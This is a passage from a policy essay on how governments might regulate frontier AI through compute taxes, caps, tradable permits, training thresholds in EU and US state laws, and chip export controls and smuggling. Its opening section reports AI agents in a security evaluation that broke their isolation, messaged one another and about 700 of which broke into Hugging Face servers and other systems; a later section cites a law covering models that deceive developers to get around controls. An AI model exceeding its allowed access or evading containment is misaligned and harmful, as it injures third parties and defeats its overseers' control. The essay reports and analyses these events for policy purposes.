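A model can also cause harm before it has any customers, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent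 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that they also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into the account of someone using another service.

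The model that did most of this was a research prototype that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as "not intended for release". Greenblatt (2026) estimates that the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. A tax on customers' queries would have raised nothing from the evaluation, and a pre-release test might never have happened because OpenAI didn't plan to release the prototype.

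Outsiders also had little chance to step in. Axios reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

This is good evidence for regulating developers before release, but not for every kind of production control. Most evaluations harm nobody outside the company, so a general tax on compute would have been as poorly targeted here as it is with the hospital and the gang, charging every harmless training run and test to reach a few dangerous ones. A rule that developers must isolate models under test, and stop the test when the isolation fails, applies only to the dangerous step.

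Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, object to reports that the models had "gone rogue", because that description shifts responsibility away from the people who turned off safeguards and failed to isolate the test environment. They argue that much of the near-term danger from AI in computer security comes from how organisations contain and deploy models, and that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release. That is a fair criticism of release tests and of limits on how capable a model may be. But it doesn't support regulating customers instead of developers, because in this case the developer had to contain the model. After the break-in, OpenAI quarantined the prototype's weights, delayed training runs and began building more isolated test environments, none of which a customer could have done.

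The case for constraining developers may weaken with time. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Any business running many agents could then cause a similar break-in, and a containment rule that applied only to developers would not cover that business.

### What the formula leaves out

Taken literally, the example implies that rules on use work better as the harm gets worse. If each unit did $10,000 of harm, a penalty at 30% of the harm would average $3,000, far more than a unit is worth to anyone in the example, so the harmful use would stop.

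That holds only if offenders can pay, expect to be caught and care about the penalty. Someone with savings of $5,000 can't pay a fine of $3 million. A hacker who works for a foreign government may never be tried, and a terrorist may want the very harm the penalty is meant to discourage. For these people b is close to zero, so no charge on the chips or on the crime changes what they do, and the government can only try to keep the model away from them.

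Keeping a model away from dangerous people may mean keeping it from everyone. In the example, this would lose the $4,950 that the 99 harmless uses are worth. Suppose that, despite the laws on use, there is a 1% chance that someone will use the model to do $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $10,000, so a ban that works is worth its cost. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected harm is $1,000 and the ban costs nearly five times what it saves. If the chance is 1% but the ban only halves it, because some dangerous people get hold of a model anyway, the ban saves $5,000, roughly what it costs. Nobody has reliable figures for these chances, and people who disagree about banning a model often disagree mainly about how large they are.

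Sastry and colleagues also worry about irreversible harm, which strengthens the case for acting early because a government can't learn from a large enough mistake and do better next time. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) applies the same reasoning to taxes. It proposes taxing harm close to the consumer when the harm grows with use and people can switch to something less harmful, and taxing it upstream when the harm comes from production itself and is hard to reverse. Its examples of irreversible harm include the unrestricted availability of powerful models without safeguards.

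The formula also leaves out the cost of delaying new products, because Jacobsen and colleagues assume no technological change and so count only products that people can already buy. A limit on training would cause such delays, and nobody can ask the future users of those products how much they would lose. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on AI could slow investment and productivity growth, but they don't estimate by how much.

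Some uses of AI also benefit people who don't pay for them. If five of the 99 harmless uses were kinds of medical research, each worth $3 a unit to outsiders, those benefits would total $15, against $10 of harm. The average harm would then be slightly below zero, and the best uniform policy would be a small subsidy for all AI use, including the gang's. Subsidizing the gang would be absurd, and this shows that a government can learn little from the average harm about which uses to discourage.

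### Setting a price or setting a limit

A government limiting production can tax each unit of compute or cap the total. If it knew exactly how much compute developers would give up at each tax rate, the choice wouldn't matter, because for any cap it could set a tax that led to the same amount of compute. The economist Martin Weitzman analyzed how the two options compare when the government doesn't know this.

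Under a tax, developers cut back until the next cut would cost them more than paying. The government therefore knows the cost of the last cut but not how much they will cut in total. Under a cap it knows the total but not the cost. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, gives the expected advantage of a tax over a cap as:

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the government's error in estimating the cost of the last cut. C″ is how fast that cost rises with each further cut, and B″ is how fast the benefit changes. B″ is negative because further cuts usually bring less benefit. The tax does better when Δ is positive, which happens when the cost of the last cut changes faster than its benefit.

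Suppose the government's cost estimate is wrong by $2 in either direction, so σ² is 4, and each further cut costs $1 more than the one before. If the benefit of cutting falls by only 50 cents each time, Δ is +1 and the tax does better by an average of $1. If the benefit falls by $3 each time, Δ is −4 and the cap does better by an average of $4. When costs turn out $2 higher than expected, developers who face a tax make two fewer cuts, which is a serious mistake if those cuts mattered a lot and sensible otherwise.

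Weitzman's examples of abrupt changes in benefit include the point at which pollution makes a river unfit for swimming, and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply the aircraft would be inefficient, since some could do it more cheaply than others, but it would still be better than offering a price per flight and hoping that enough aircraft turned up.

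Catastrophic AI risk may rise sharply once models pass some level of ability. If models above that level can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, a cap is safer than a tax because staying below the level matters a great deal. A tax suits a data centre's electricity use better, because the strain on the grid usually grows gradually. But Weitzman's argument for a cap assumes that the government is capping the source of the danger, which here is the models' ability. A cap on training compute limits only the number of operations, and developers get more ability from the same number as their methods improve. A model could therefore pass the dangerous level even if the government enforced the cap perfectly.

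The number of firms also affects the choice. When many firms face different costs, a single tax leads those that can cut cheaply to cut most, and officials don't need to identify them. Weitzman shows that this advantage grows with the number of independent producers and disappears if their costs all move together. Frontier developers are few, and they buy similar chips and use similar training methods, so the advantage would be smaller for a tax on them than for a tax on millions of deployers. One government can apply Weitzman's test without waiting for others to agree. According to Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, each jurisdiction can choose the policy that suits it by the same comparison of slopes, even when pollution crosses borders, provided that the uncertainties in different places are independent.

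Taxes and caps may both be impractical if officials can't measure the harmful activity. Weitzman pointed out that officials can hardly measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but they can easily check whether the mine has installed a particular kind of anti-pollution equipment. Similarly, nobody could have worked out a tax on the risk of escape during the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but an inspector could have checked whether the test environment was cut off from the internet.

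### Taxes on tokens, compute and electricity

Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. They also compare three things that a government could tax, including tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Developers often charge customers by the token.

| What the government taxes | What the tax reaches | What it misses | How firms could avoid it |
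|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold to customers | Use of hosted models | Most training and development | Run models in-house |
| Purchases of data-centre compute | Training and use on rented chips | Work on a firm's own chips | Build or buy data centres |
| Electricity and water at data centres | Training and use, on rented or owned chips | Differences between harmful and harmless work | Move to a place with lower taxes |

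Broader coverage comes with less accurate targeting here. A tax on electricity reaches nearly all AI work, including internal tests like OpenAI's, but treats all of it alike. A tax on tokens is closer to the user, but in the example it would still be the 10-cent charge, because a token in a fraudulent email is taxed the same as one in a medical summary. It also encourages companies to bring the work in-house.

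Even the physical quantities are hard to measure. Utilities already meter electricity and water, but Faivre and Cen point out that a data centre may do other work besides AI, and that officials would struggle to tell which kilowatt-hours went to AI. Using a litre of water also does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one. Developers are hard to define too. Many businesses train someone else's model a little further to fit it to their own work, and a tax on all training would discourage this. If the tax applied only above a certain size, firms would have a reason to stay just below it.

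The company that pays a tax may not be the one that bears its cost, a distinction economists call incidence. A data centre can pass an electricity tax on to developers, who can pass it on to deployers, who can raise their own prices. Faivre and Cen note that the government may want this, because higher prices discourage use. But it can also shift the cost from large developers to small deployers and poorer customers. In the example, the hospital might give up some useful summaries over a price rise that the gang would barely notice, if fraud pays well enough. Demand would then respond least in the harmful use, and even the 1% recovered by the best uniform charge would shrink.

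Leakage also depends on what the government taxes. Companies can train a model in another country, so a tax on data centres may move them abroad. Faivre and Cen consider this a reason for governments to coordinate, and to tax consumption, because customers move less readily than computers. A tax on subscriptions in France can apply wherever the chips are, but it won't reach someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

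Faivre and Cen would not tax harms such as discrimination or violations of privacy, because a tax would imply that a company may do these things as long as it pays. For the dangers of very capable models, they suggest taxing unusually high profits, but they admit that such a tax doesn't distinguish good uses from bad ones. Its main value would be the revenue. In the 2026 financial year, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's centre for testing AI models, while a developer can spend hundreds of millions on training one model. A modest tax could pay for many more inspectors, even if it didn't change what developers do.

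### Tradable permits

A cap can keep some of the flexibility of a tax if firms can trade their shares of the cap. Under the European Union's carbon market, companies need a permit for each tonne they emit, and those that can cut emissions cheaply sell permits to those that can't. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a similar system for large training runs. A regulator would cap the compute available for these runs and issue permits to use it. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and developers with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same run.

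The weighting is essential because trade in compute differs from trade in carbon. When one power company sells a carbon permit to another, the same amount of carbon is emitted in a different place. Without weighting, when a careful AI developer sells a compute permit to a careless one, total compute stays the same but the danger rises. If the careless developer needs two permits for every unit of compute, the sale halves the training the permits allow, which may offset the extra danger. The regulator would have to get that ratio right for each developer. Even then, the weights would not account for differences between developers' customers.

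Christoph accepts that "Compute is not harm" and that permits would have to work alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. Developers might split a large run into smaller ones to stay below the threshold. The proposal relies on random audits and rising penalties to make splitting runs cost more than complying.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) also propose permits, but to reduce AI's energy use and emissions and to help academics and small companies compete. Their system would reward firms that run models with fewer operations. They connect it to safety mainly by arguing that powerful AI is more dangerous in the hands of only a few companies.

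Greater efficiency usually lowers emissions, since fewer operations usually mean less electricity. But emissions also depend on how the electricity is generated. Bornstein and Bedi object to an earlier proposal to tax data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour because it would penalise those that run on clean energy. Greater efficiency could also increase catastrophic risk, because it lets more people train and run a dangerous model with the chips they have. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export rules gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek a strong reason to find cheaper methods. A permit system that rewarded efficiency would give every developer such a reason, and a compute threshold meant to catch dangerous models would go out of date sooner.

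Bornstein and Bedi also mention a simpler idea, modelled on bottle deposits. A developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problem within a set period. Unlike a tax on compute, this would cost a careful developer little, and it would cover harm during testing as well as after release. Because the developer pays in advance, the government would have the money even if the company later went bankrupt. The deposit could cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but no developer could afford one large enough to cover an epidemic.

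## At which point in the chain is a production rule easiest to enforce?

A climate rule usually costs less to run at the mine or well than at the chimney or exhaust pipe. Supporters of limits on fuel supply give three reasons for this. First, a few large firms extract most of the fuel, so officials have fewer companies to check. Second, those firms already measure what they sell because they pay taxes on it, whereas a steel mill has to calculate its own emissions and knows far more about them than any inspector. Third, a limit on extraction affects every later buyer through the price, while carbon markets that regulate emitters tend to exempt small ones because monitoring them would cost too much.

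AI hardware comes from even fewer firms than fuel does. Mansur counted 150 refineries in the United States alone, whereas only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2020 TSMC did about 90% of the contract manufacturing of advanced chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the kind most AI developers use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide most of the rented computing power outside China.

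Cloud companies already bill customers for the chips they rent, much as oil companies meter their barrels. But the number of chips, unlike the number of barrels, is a poor measure of the harm they will do.

The comparison between chips and fuel is weakest on coverage. Fuel burns only once, so a limit on extraction soon limits burning too. A chip works for years after it is sold, and anyone with a trained model can copy it without buying more chips. A limit on new chips therefore restricts the next generation of models much more than existing ones.

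### Chips and data centres

Supporters of regulating AI through its hardware say compute has four properties that make it easier to regulate. It is detectable, because a large training run needs a building full of chips and a lot of power and cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speed. And the industry that makes it is concentrated. Data, algorithms and trained models do worse on most of these counts, mainly because they are easy to copy. Talented researchers are also essential to AI, but a government can't quantify talent, and restricting where researchers work would threaten their civil liberties.

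How easy a training run is to detect depends on its size. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large run, or about 3 × 10²¹ in 90 days. It draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. By these figures, the compute thresholds in current laws correspond to very different amounts of hardware.

| Training operations | Where the threshold applies | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Power, before cooling |
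|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU, basic duties | about 32 | about 40 kilowatts |
| 10²⁵ | EU, extra duties for the most capable models | about 3,200 | about 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | California, New York and Illinois | about 32,000 | about 40 megawatts |

A site drawing 40 megawatts uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes, so its owner can't easily hide it from the local utility. Thirty-two chips are much easier to hide because they fit in a cabinet or two. Newer chips each do more work, so reaching any of these thresholds takes less hardware over time.

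By late 2026, some of the four properties have held up better than others. Officials can still find the largest data centres, but they can't tell from that what the chips are doing, and a developer may be able to spread one training run over several sites. Exclusion works only if the person holding the chips is willing to cooperate. That person may be the one the government hopes to stop, or may be renting to them, which is why American officials extended their licensing rules to remote access in November 2026. Official counts miss smuggled chips. Concentration may also decline. The market shares above are several years old, a Chinese manufacturer was making fairly advanced chips for Huawei's phones by 2023, and export controls give China another reason to build its own supply chain, which it had started doing before the controls took effect.

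Counting chips has become more useful because developers now get much of a model's ability from work done after the main training run, including while the model answers a question. A count of training operations can miss that work, but all of it needs chips. Still, a chip count shows only who could build a dangerous model, not whether they keep it in a sealed environment during testing. That containment failed in the Hugging Face break-in.

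To learn more, officials would need data-centre owners to report on their customers. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required something close to this. It would have made operators of computing clusters check who their customers were, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws and proposals by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and the state laws that followed put no duties on data centres.

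### Counting the operations in a training run

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to start duties at the model. A compute threshold saves officials from judging each model individually, and a developer can usually estimate before training how much compute a model will use.

The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023, when no publicly known model had reached it. The EU has two thresholds. According to CSIS, basic duties on documentation and copyright begin at 10²³ operations, and a model enters the top group at 10²⁵. European officials can also place a model below 10²⁵ in that group if they think it dangerous enough.

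The AI Act defines the top group's duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the detail. For example, developers who sign the code agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. They also agree to bring in outside evaluators, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

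SB 1047 was stricter in some ways. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million. Its sponsors added the cost test because falling chip prices would otherwise have brought in more and more ordinary models. Developers would have had to write safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts that critics called the shutdown duty technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Newsom objected to the threshold. He warned in his veto message that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

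### What the count leaves out

OpenAI's o1 models, released that same month, are a good example. OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem step by step before answering, and it did better the longer it had to think. A far smaller version released alongside it, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it almost certain that o1-mini would have fallen outside SB 1047, and note that people disagree about whether the bill would have covered even the full-sized o1. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched o1 in both subjects. Coding skill matters for safety because breaking into computers requires much of the same skill.

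These models expose two gaps in a threshold on training compute. It does not measure the compute a model uses at run time, though a user can improve the answers by paying for more of it, or how many copies are running. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less compute to train. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and an official could not have learned that number from the compute used to train their models.

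Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, may also make total training compute a less reliable measure of a model's ability. Developers once used about 99% of their training compute for pre-training. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers estimated that later stages used 10–20% and expected that share to grow. California's current law, SB 53, partly addresses this by counting reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards its compute threshold. But two models with the same total can still differ greatly in ability if an operation used for reinforcement learning adds more ability than one used for pre-training.

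Developers and officials may also disagree about what belongs in the total. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training, 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, and another 2 × 10²⁵ on having an older model write practice problems for the new one. The American laws apply only if this synthetic data counts, because it raises the total from 9 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and it may be unclear whether the lost work counts. A model that keeps learning after release might add to its total indefinitely.

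Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer such questions. But they worry that the answers would have to be precise and would soon be out of date, and that developers near the line would gain by choosing the most convenient answer. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* reports a similar worry that the law creates a "regulatory cliff", with companies stopping just short of 10²⁶.

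Even if training compute could be counted perfectly, a fixed threshold would become less useful over time. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that training methods have often doubled in efficiency about every 16 months. If that pace has held since October 2023, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations then would need only about 2 × 10²⁵ now, which is below California's threshold but still above the EU's. Meanwhile, the compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months from 2010 to 2023, a rate that turns 10²⁵ into 10²⁶ in about 20 months. A fixed threshold can therefore miss an efficient new model while covering a growing number of models that are no longer at the frontier.

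Within one family of models trained by the same method, more training compute reliably reduces the errors that training is designed to reduce. Compute is less reliable for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, and even less reliable for predictions across models trained by different methods or in different years.

Recent data are thin, because outsiders often have to estimate how much compute a developer used. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that makes such estimates, listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Another 15 or so fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The list of three didn't include Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had restricted a month earlier because of its reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Mythos may well have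 passed 10²⁶ without Epoch having enough information to list it. If so, its absence is evidence that outsiders can't check the threshold, not that a small model became dangerous. CSIS infers from the list that California's main duties would reach only xAI and OpenAI, but that may be an undercount if Epoch lacked the information to list other developers' models.

A law could skip the count and apply to any model with a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a serious drawback, which is that a developer who would face new duties on discovering such an ability has a reason not to look for it. At present, the public depends on developers to look. The ability may also emerge halfway through training, when it is hardest to measure. Europe's power to designate smaller models avoids some of these problems because officials can act on outside evidence, but the model may already be in use by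 then.

### Making the company the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to any company whose AI spending passes a threshold. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration. A company above the threshold would be accountable for all its risky activities, whichever of its models they involved.

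Some advocates of regulating AI developers rather than individual models compare developers with banks. Regulators supervise the whole bank because bad management can quickly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. Like a bank, an AI developer might fail in ways that aren't properties of any particular product. It might let a rival state steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its security systems. Two models can also be dangerous only in combination, for example if one is a skilled agent with no knowledge of pathogens and the other has that knowledge but little skill as an agent.

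Regulating the company also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, so a law that requires a report on each new one has to define "new". A company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in any of its models. Regulators can also track a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

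Accounting can also lead to disputes. For example, a firm that uses the same data centres for AI research and for its search engine would have to divide the cost between them. But companies already keep audited accounts and tax officials regularly deal with such disputes, whereas few officials have any experience of counting training operations.

A developer that spends $1.5 billion a year could try to evade a spending threshold by splitting into two companies that spend $750 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat commonly controlled companies as one in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that a split would be easy to spot among so few firms. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), guards against splitting revenue by adding a developer's revenue to that of all its affiliates, meaning companies that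 control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Partnerships are harder to deal with. If a cloud company provides most of a start-up's money and chips in return for a minority stake, it may not control the start-up, and the cloud company's revenue probably wouldn't count towards the start-up's total.

Whether a law covers a new entrant can depend on which company figure it uses. A start-up might raise $3 billion and plan to spend half of it on training in its first year, before it has anything to sell. A threshold based on planned spending would cover it at once, while one based on last year's revenue, which the American states chose, would treat it as a small company. Neither would cover an entrant that builds a capable model cheaply. DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million on its R1 model, though CSIS notes that the work leading up to it seems to have cost far more. A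 pending bill in Michigan is meant to reach such cases. It would cover models that cost over $5 million in compute if the developer has spent over $100 million on compute in the past year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach wouldn't be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They have no good answer for that situation. They think strict limits on possessing or using such models would endanger personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between governments, so they put more emphasis on strengthening critical infrastructure against attack.

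Production rules imposed on developers are hard to enforce abroad, and this is their largest gap. New York can impose duties on a foreign company that sells its models there. It has little power over one that has no staff, customers or property in the United States and puts its model weights online. American officials can't inspect that company's accounts or make it report its plans. They can still try to deny it chips, because the chip supply chain runs through the United States and its allies.

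The easiest enforcement point depends on where the developer is. Officials can supervise domestic developers directly, because there are only a handful of known companies whose records they can request and whose offices they can visit. They don't need an exact count of operations for this, though a compute threshold can help them identify which companies to supervise. For developers abroad, they usually have to rely on controlling chips and data centres instead. Rules are hard to enforce on the model itself once copies are in circulation.

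### What the American state laws require

California, New York and Illinois each combine a compute trigger with a revenue trigger. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that most duties in California's SB 53 apply only if a developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act use the same two figures. A developer that passes the compute threshold with less revenue has lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about the model and reporting serious incidents.

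| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

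None of the three regulates deployers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the New York law does not cover businesses that only license, host or build on other companies' models. The law also exempts universities doing research, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, and it applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York.

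States have so far avoided the conflicting definitions of covered models that Ball and Ramakrishnan feared. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated, and Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) adds that each lets developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards. The states could still disagree about whether synthetic data or failed runs count towards the 10²⁶ threshold.

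These are mostly disclosure laws. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results and how it protects unreleased weights. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which a law on deployers could not require. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

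None of the three laws caps the compute developers may use or the number of models they may train. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that no California law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. SB 53 does oblige a large developer to follow its own framework, so a promise in it to withhold a dangerous model has legal force. But the developer writes the framework and can later weaken that promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

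Illinois comes closest to making production conditional. According to the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. To meet these conditions, the developer has to identify itself but doesn't have to show that its model is safe.

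Analysts disagree about whether anyone can check the disclosures. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) is more hopeful, and describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify what they say. Both consider independent checking important, and Ziosi thinks California needs more capacity for it. By January 2027 the state's technology department must recommend whether to change the thresholds, considering whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

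The Illinois audit is a partial answer. The auditor must see unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the developer, and can't be paid according to the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, points out that banks paid the credit rating agencies that rated their securities, and that the agencies gave top grades to many bad mortgage investments before the financial crisis. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of revenue, and the share is smaller for larger developers. The EU's maximum is 3%.

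Some serious events may not have to be reported. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers certain security failures that cause death or injury, and catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in caused no reported deaths or injuries and no reported damage on that scale, so OpenAI's duty to report it to California would have depended on whether its agents had deceived the company and clearly raised the risk of catastrophe by doing so.

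## How are limits on chips and computing power evaded?

American officials can't inspect a Chinese developer's offices, so they try to limit the chips it can get. The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times since. These export controls are the best-documented test of a limit on computing power.

However, they test export controls, which aim to keep chips away from one group of buyers rather than reduce the number of chips in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the latest rule, also commits the United States to promoting the use of American technology worldwide. If Nvidia can't sell a chip in Shanghai and sells it in Texas instead, the policy has worked. A policy against accidents or misuse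 would have to count the chip in Texas too.

Export controls are also harder to enforce than a domestic cap or a treaty would be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling a controlled chip is legal inside China. The controls therefore show how well one government can keep chips from buyers when the buyers' government doesn't help.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved AI chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as about 2.5 H100s. The median estimate is roughly a third of China's total computing power for AI and 3% of the world's.

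The researchers reached this figure by two methods. The first uses evidence from outside China: indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. The researchers reduced that number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increased it because officials and journalists don't find every scheme. They assumed that investigators find about 25% of diverted chips, within a range of 10–80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true total is four times what investigators found if the rate is 25%, and ten times if it is 10%. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

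Two cases account for nearly 90% of the 282,000. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company, though the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went, and the low end of the estimate assumes that none of them reached China.

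The second method multiplies the number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, the researchers assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The central values, 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. They then added about a fifth for chips that bypass dealers. Over the two years, this method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

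Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged in late 2023 that smuggling was still fairly small. It later estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The analyst Aqib Zakaria extended that work to the end of 2025 and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates overlap, but this supports them less than it would if they were independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

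Stricter rules can increase smuggling. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in over $1 billion of AI chips between then and July, when the department relented.

### Catching smugglers

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five federal prosecutions. These cases move slowly compared with the chip market. In the Supermicro case, a Taiwanese broker pleaded guilty in November 2026 and will be sentenced in September 2027. A co-founder of the company has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Prosecutors in Taiwan have indicted nine people over a separate set of 130 servers, and allege that 74 of them entered China.

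Inspections don't reliably prevent evasion. According to the Supermicro indictment, participants in the scheme deceived the company's inspectors and Commerce Department officials.

Smuggling chips pays well. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a dealer who buys $100 million of chips might gain $50–100 million before expenses. If the chance of getting caught is one in four, a fine would have to be $200–400 million to cancel the expected gain. The threat of prison adds to the deterrent, but only for people American or allied police can arrest.

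Much of the checking falls to the companies that sell the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he probably learned around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, complains that Huang would not or could not say how many, and calls this at minimum "a massive compliance failure". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress's Jensen Huang Hearings* (2026) adds that Nvidia stopped selling directly to one customer, Megaspeed, in June 2025 but kept defending it in public, and later gave the Commerce Department an incomplete account of what it had sold. McGuire reports that chips kept reaching Megaspeed through Nvidia's other customers.

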